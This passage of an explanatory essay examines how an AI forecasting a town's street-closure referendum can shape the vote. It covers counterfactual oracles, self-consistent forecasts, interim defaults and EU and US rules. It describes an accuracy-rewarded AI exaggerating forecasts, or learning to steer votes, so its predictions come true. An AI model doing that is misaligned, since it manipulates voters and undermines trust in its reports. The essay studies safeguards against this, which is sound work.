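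The Canadian judgment concerned a government that stopped newspapers from publishing. If the town's council told its own AI not to publish a forecast, it would restrict nobody else's speech, so the free-speech objection has less force. The objection about unequal access still applies, because the council would have the forecast and residents wouldn't.

### Which figure should the AI publish?

If the AI does publish a forecast, a vote share with a range is better than a win probability, which leads many people to expect a landslide. If the town's AI is typically off by three points in either direction, it might announce "52%, and very probably between 46% and 58%". That range includes both a win and a loss, so it gives neither side much reason to stay at home. It doesn't prevent a bandwagon effect, though, because some readers will remember only the 52%.

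The AI also has to decide whether to forecast the vote as it would be without a published forecast or as it would be with one. With the mild bandwagon effect from earlier, closure would get 52% if the AI published nothing and 52.9% if it published the self-consistent forecast. A resident who treats her neighbours' opinions as evidence about the plan should want the 52%, because the extra 0.9 points come from people who followed the forecast. A bus operator planning for the day after the vote should want the 52.9%.

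For a referendum, estimating the result as if no forecast were published has a practical advantage, because the AI can work from surveys and past votes without knowing how residents would respond to its announcement. If it publishes 52% and closure gets 52.6%, the forecast wasn't wrong, provided that the AI made clear what it was estimating. But nobody can check the estimate directly, because the vote without a forecast never took place, and a forecaster could blame any miss on the effect of publication. Sealed forecasts in other towns would provide a check.

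The self-consistent figure is easier to check against the count, but when several figures are self-consistent, the AI can choose among them. It could give up that choice by committing to a rule in advance. For example, it could start from the result it expects without a forecast, correct that figure repeatedly for the effect of publishing it, and announce the range between the first figure and the last. In the mild bandwagon example, the range is 52% to 52.9%, and the result falls within it if residents take any figure in the range as the forecast.

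Even without discretion, an AI following such a rule can still influence the result. In the earlier example with 120 joiners, forecasts of 40% and 60% are both self-consistent. If the AI estimates that closure would get 52% without a forecast, its range runs from 52% to 60%, the joiners support closure, and closure wins. If it estimates 49%, its range runs from 40% to 49%, and closure loses. A three-point error in the AI's initial estimate could therefore decide the referendum.

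An AI could also publish several scenarios. Boeken and colleagues give the example of climate scientists, who forecast temperatures separately for different levels of pollution. The town's AI could announce that closure will probably get 54% if turnout is 50%, and 49% if turnout is 70%. Residents would learn that the result depends on who votes, which they couldn't learn from a single figure. But scenarios are harder to remember and report, and a campaign could quote only the one it liked.

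Forecasts of problems need different treatment, because people usually want the forecasts to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that users want an AI's predictions of risks to be self-negating. If the town's AI forecasts two-hour queues at the polling station, the council can open a second station, and the queues never form. Nobody would want the AI to keep that forecast secret, or to adjust it until it came true.

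### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

If an AI is rewarded for accurate forecasts, a good format doesn't remove its incentive to exaggerate. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose the AI forecasts referendums in 100 towns. After it has made each forecast, a random draw decides what happens next. In about ten towns, nobody sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the result and scores it. In the other 90, the AI publishes the forecast and gets a score of zero, however accurate it turns out to be:

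reward = I × score

Here, I is 1 if nobody reads the forecast and 0 otherwise. The AI doesn't know the result of the draw when it chooses its forecast, so it does best by choosing the one that would score well if nobody read it.

In the earlier drift example, if the chance of closure would be 60% without the forecast's influence, an AI scored in the usual way does best by announcing 100%. The counterfactual oracle does best by announcing 60%, because in the towns that count towards its reward, exaggerating would increase its error without changing the chance of closure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows with a causal diagram that the outcome after publication doesn't affect the AI's reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence it.

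The published forecasts will be wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When someone read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those that were read. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 when someone read the network's prediction of 6.

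A self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5, and publishing it would have raised the profit to 10.5. It would have been exactly right, but it would have changed the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual prediction changed the profit by only 1.8 and missed by the same amount. For a vote, a forecast that is somewhat wrong seems better than an accurate one that changes the result more, as long as readers know what the figure means.

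The design removes the AI's reason to choose a forecast for its effect on the decision. It doesn't address the influence of honest forecasts, or campaigns that feed the AI false data. The experiment also doesn't show whether the design would restrain an AI that could reason about its own training, because the network it used was far too simple to do so.

This method is also slow because the AI learns only from the ten towns where nobody reads its forecast. A national presidential election would provide at most one example every few years. In those ten towns, the AI must also not use its forecast to set the bollards, since that would influence the vote even though nobody reads the forecast.

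Withholding a forecast is harder when there are other forecasters. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after withholding the first one's answer. The first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people have read the second answer. Real elections have many pollsters, betting markets and chatbots. If several AI companies withheld forecasts in different towns, each company's AI would learn from votes that the others' forecasts had influenced. To avoid this, the companies would need to withhold their forecasts in the same towns.

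*Counterfactual Planning* describes a variant that would give the town a forecast for every vote. The AI models a world where nobody reads its answer and gives the answer that would be most accurate there. But if its model of an uninfluenced vote is wrong, the town would have no unread forecasts to compare with real results and so find the error.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an AI to a short list of safe answers. This could stop the AI from writing a persuasive message, but it wouldn't help much with a referendum, where "closure will win" might be the most influential answer. They acknowledge that this design is worst suited to questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

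### What should the AI do with the street?

If an AI closes the street before the vote because it expects closure to win, the most useful change is to make the interim closure easy to reverse. Changing how the AI publishes forecasts has no effect in this case. In the earlier example, closing the street early raised the vote for closure from 48% to 53%, because reopening would have taken 5 hours of everyone's time. If the AI uses movable planters and leaves the bus stops where they are, reopening takes only 1 hour, and closure gets 49% and loses.

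A lighter trial may give residents a poorer idea of the real plan, because planters look worse than repaved ground and shops have less reason to change their deliveries. Residents may also change their minds after living with the arrangement, even if it is easy to reverse, as many seem to have done in Stockholm. Most people would consider that influence legitimate if the council had chosen the trial openly, but it is harder to defend if an AI chose it based on a guess about how people would vote.

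This is why the default should be chosen independently of the forecast. The council could decide on an arrangement before the AI estimates support, for example by keeping the street open until the vote or closing it for a fixed trial period. A campaign would then gain nothing by pushing the estimate from 48% to 51%. The drawback is that the AI ignores what may be good information about what residents want. When the default is hard to reverse and the AI usually names the better-supported side, following the forecast can let that side win more often. When the default is easy to reverse, ignoring the forecast does little harm, so an independent default works best when it is also easy to reverse.

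If the council still wants the AI to use its forecasts, it could replace the sharp threshold at 50% with a lottery. Suppose the chance of closing the street early rises steadily from 0% at an estimate of 45% to 100% at an estimate of 55%. Supporters who push the estimate from 48% to 51% then raise that chance from 30% to 60%, instead of from 0% to 100%. But campaigns would gain from moving the estimate anywhere in that ten-point range, instead of only near 50%.

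The lottery would also show how much the interim default affects votes. Suppose the AI estimates 50% in 20 similar towns, and the draw closes the street in ten of them. If early closure shifts the vote by 10 points, the effect would be clear even if other causes move each town's vote by about three points, because the measured difference would typically be off by only about 1.3 points. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly suggest funding a research project recommended by an AI alongside one picked at random, then comparing the two. But residents may reasonably object to a lottery for their main street, and a single town bears the inconvenience without learning much from its own draw.

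The council could instead use one system to forecast the vote and another to run the street. The system running the street could receive traffic forecasts but no estimate of the vote, so it would have no predicted result to follow. The forecasting system could not improve its record by moving bollards. The same reasoning might support having one judge rule on a preliminary injunction and another decide the case, since the second judge would have no earlier prediction to defend.

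Separation can fail without anyone breaking a rule. The forecaster might post its figure on the council's website, where the street's controller can read it. If the forecaster and the controller are copies of the same language model, they might also reach the same estimate from the same messages. The council would therefore need to restrict what the controller uses as well as what it receives, for instance by requiring it to justify each decision on traffic or safety grounds. No experiment with votes has tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives.

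### How current rules treat forecasters

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The category excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. The European Commission's *Recital 62* bases the category on the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote, and of harm to democracy and the rule of law.

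High-risk systems remain legal, but a company must assess their risks before putting them on the EU market. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions, and also meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task.

These rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation that extended the deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The election category will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That is too late to cover France's presidential election in spring 2027.

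The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on what the category includes, with final versions due by the end of 2026. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy, analyses the draft. The table gives some of the draft's examples.

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot built to win support for a candidate or policy | Yes |
| Tool that matches a voter's views to a party | Yes |
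| AI that targets political advertisements | Yes |
| General chatbot that declines to give voting advice | No |
| Recommender system that shows some political content | No |
| Tool for campaign logistics or donor data | No |

A system falls into the category only if it is directed towards influencing voters, not just capable of it. An honest forecaster would probably fall outside the category, because its purpose is to inform people. An AI that learned to steer votes because it was rewarded for accuracy might also fall outside it, because its developers never intended it to influence anyone. The private forecast that led the bus operator to print leaflets could be excluded too, because voters never see it. EPD wants the final guidelines to cover predictive systems whose output feeds directly into attempts to influence voters.

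American regulators have become more permissive about election betting. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, tried to stop Kalshi from offering election contracts, but Kalshi won in court in 2024. Under new leadership, the commission dropped its appeal in 2025 and withdrew a proposed rule that would have banned such contracts as a form of gaming. A new proposal in June 2026 explicitly leaves elections out of its definition of gaming. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that someone could manipulate election odds to support a campaign without declaring it. An AI that repeated manipulated odds without questioning them would spread them further.

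Chatbot companies also set their own limits on election answers, and their products behave differently. In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended candidates about twice as often as Claude. The EU draft would encourage companies to limit these answers, because a general chatbot without safeguards on election questions could count as a voter advice tool.

But a rule against recommending candidates doesn't cover questions about who will win. Even strategic advice like Claude's in Los Angeles depends on a forecast. A useful policy would require the chatbot to show that forecast, with its date, sources and range, so voters could check it. It would also require the chatbot to give every user the same forecast, whichever side they support. Regulators or researchers could test this by asking the same question from many accounts.
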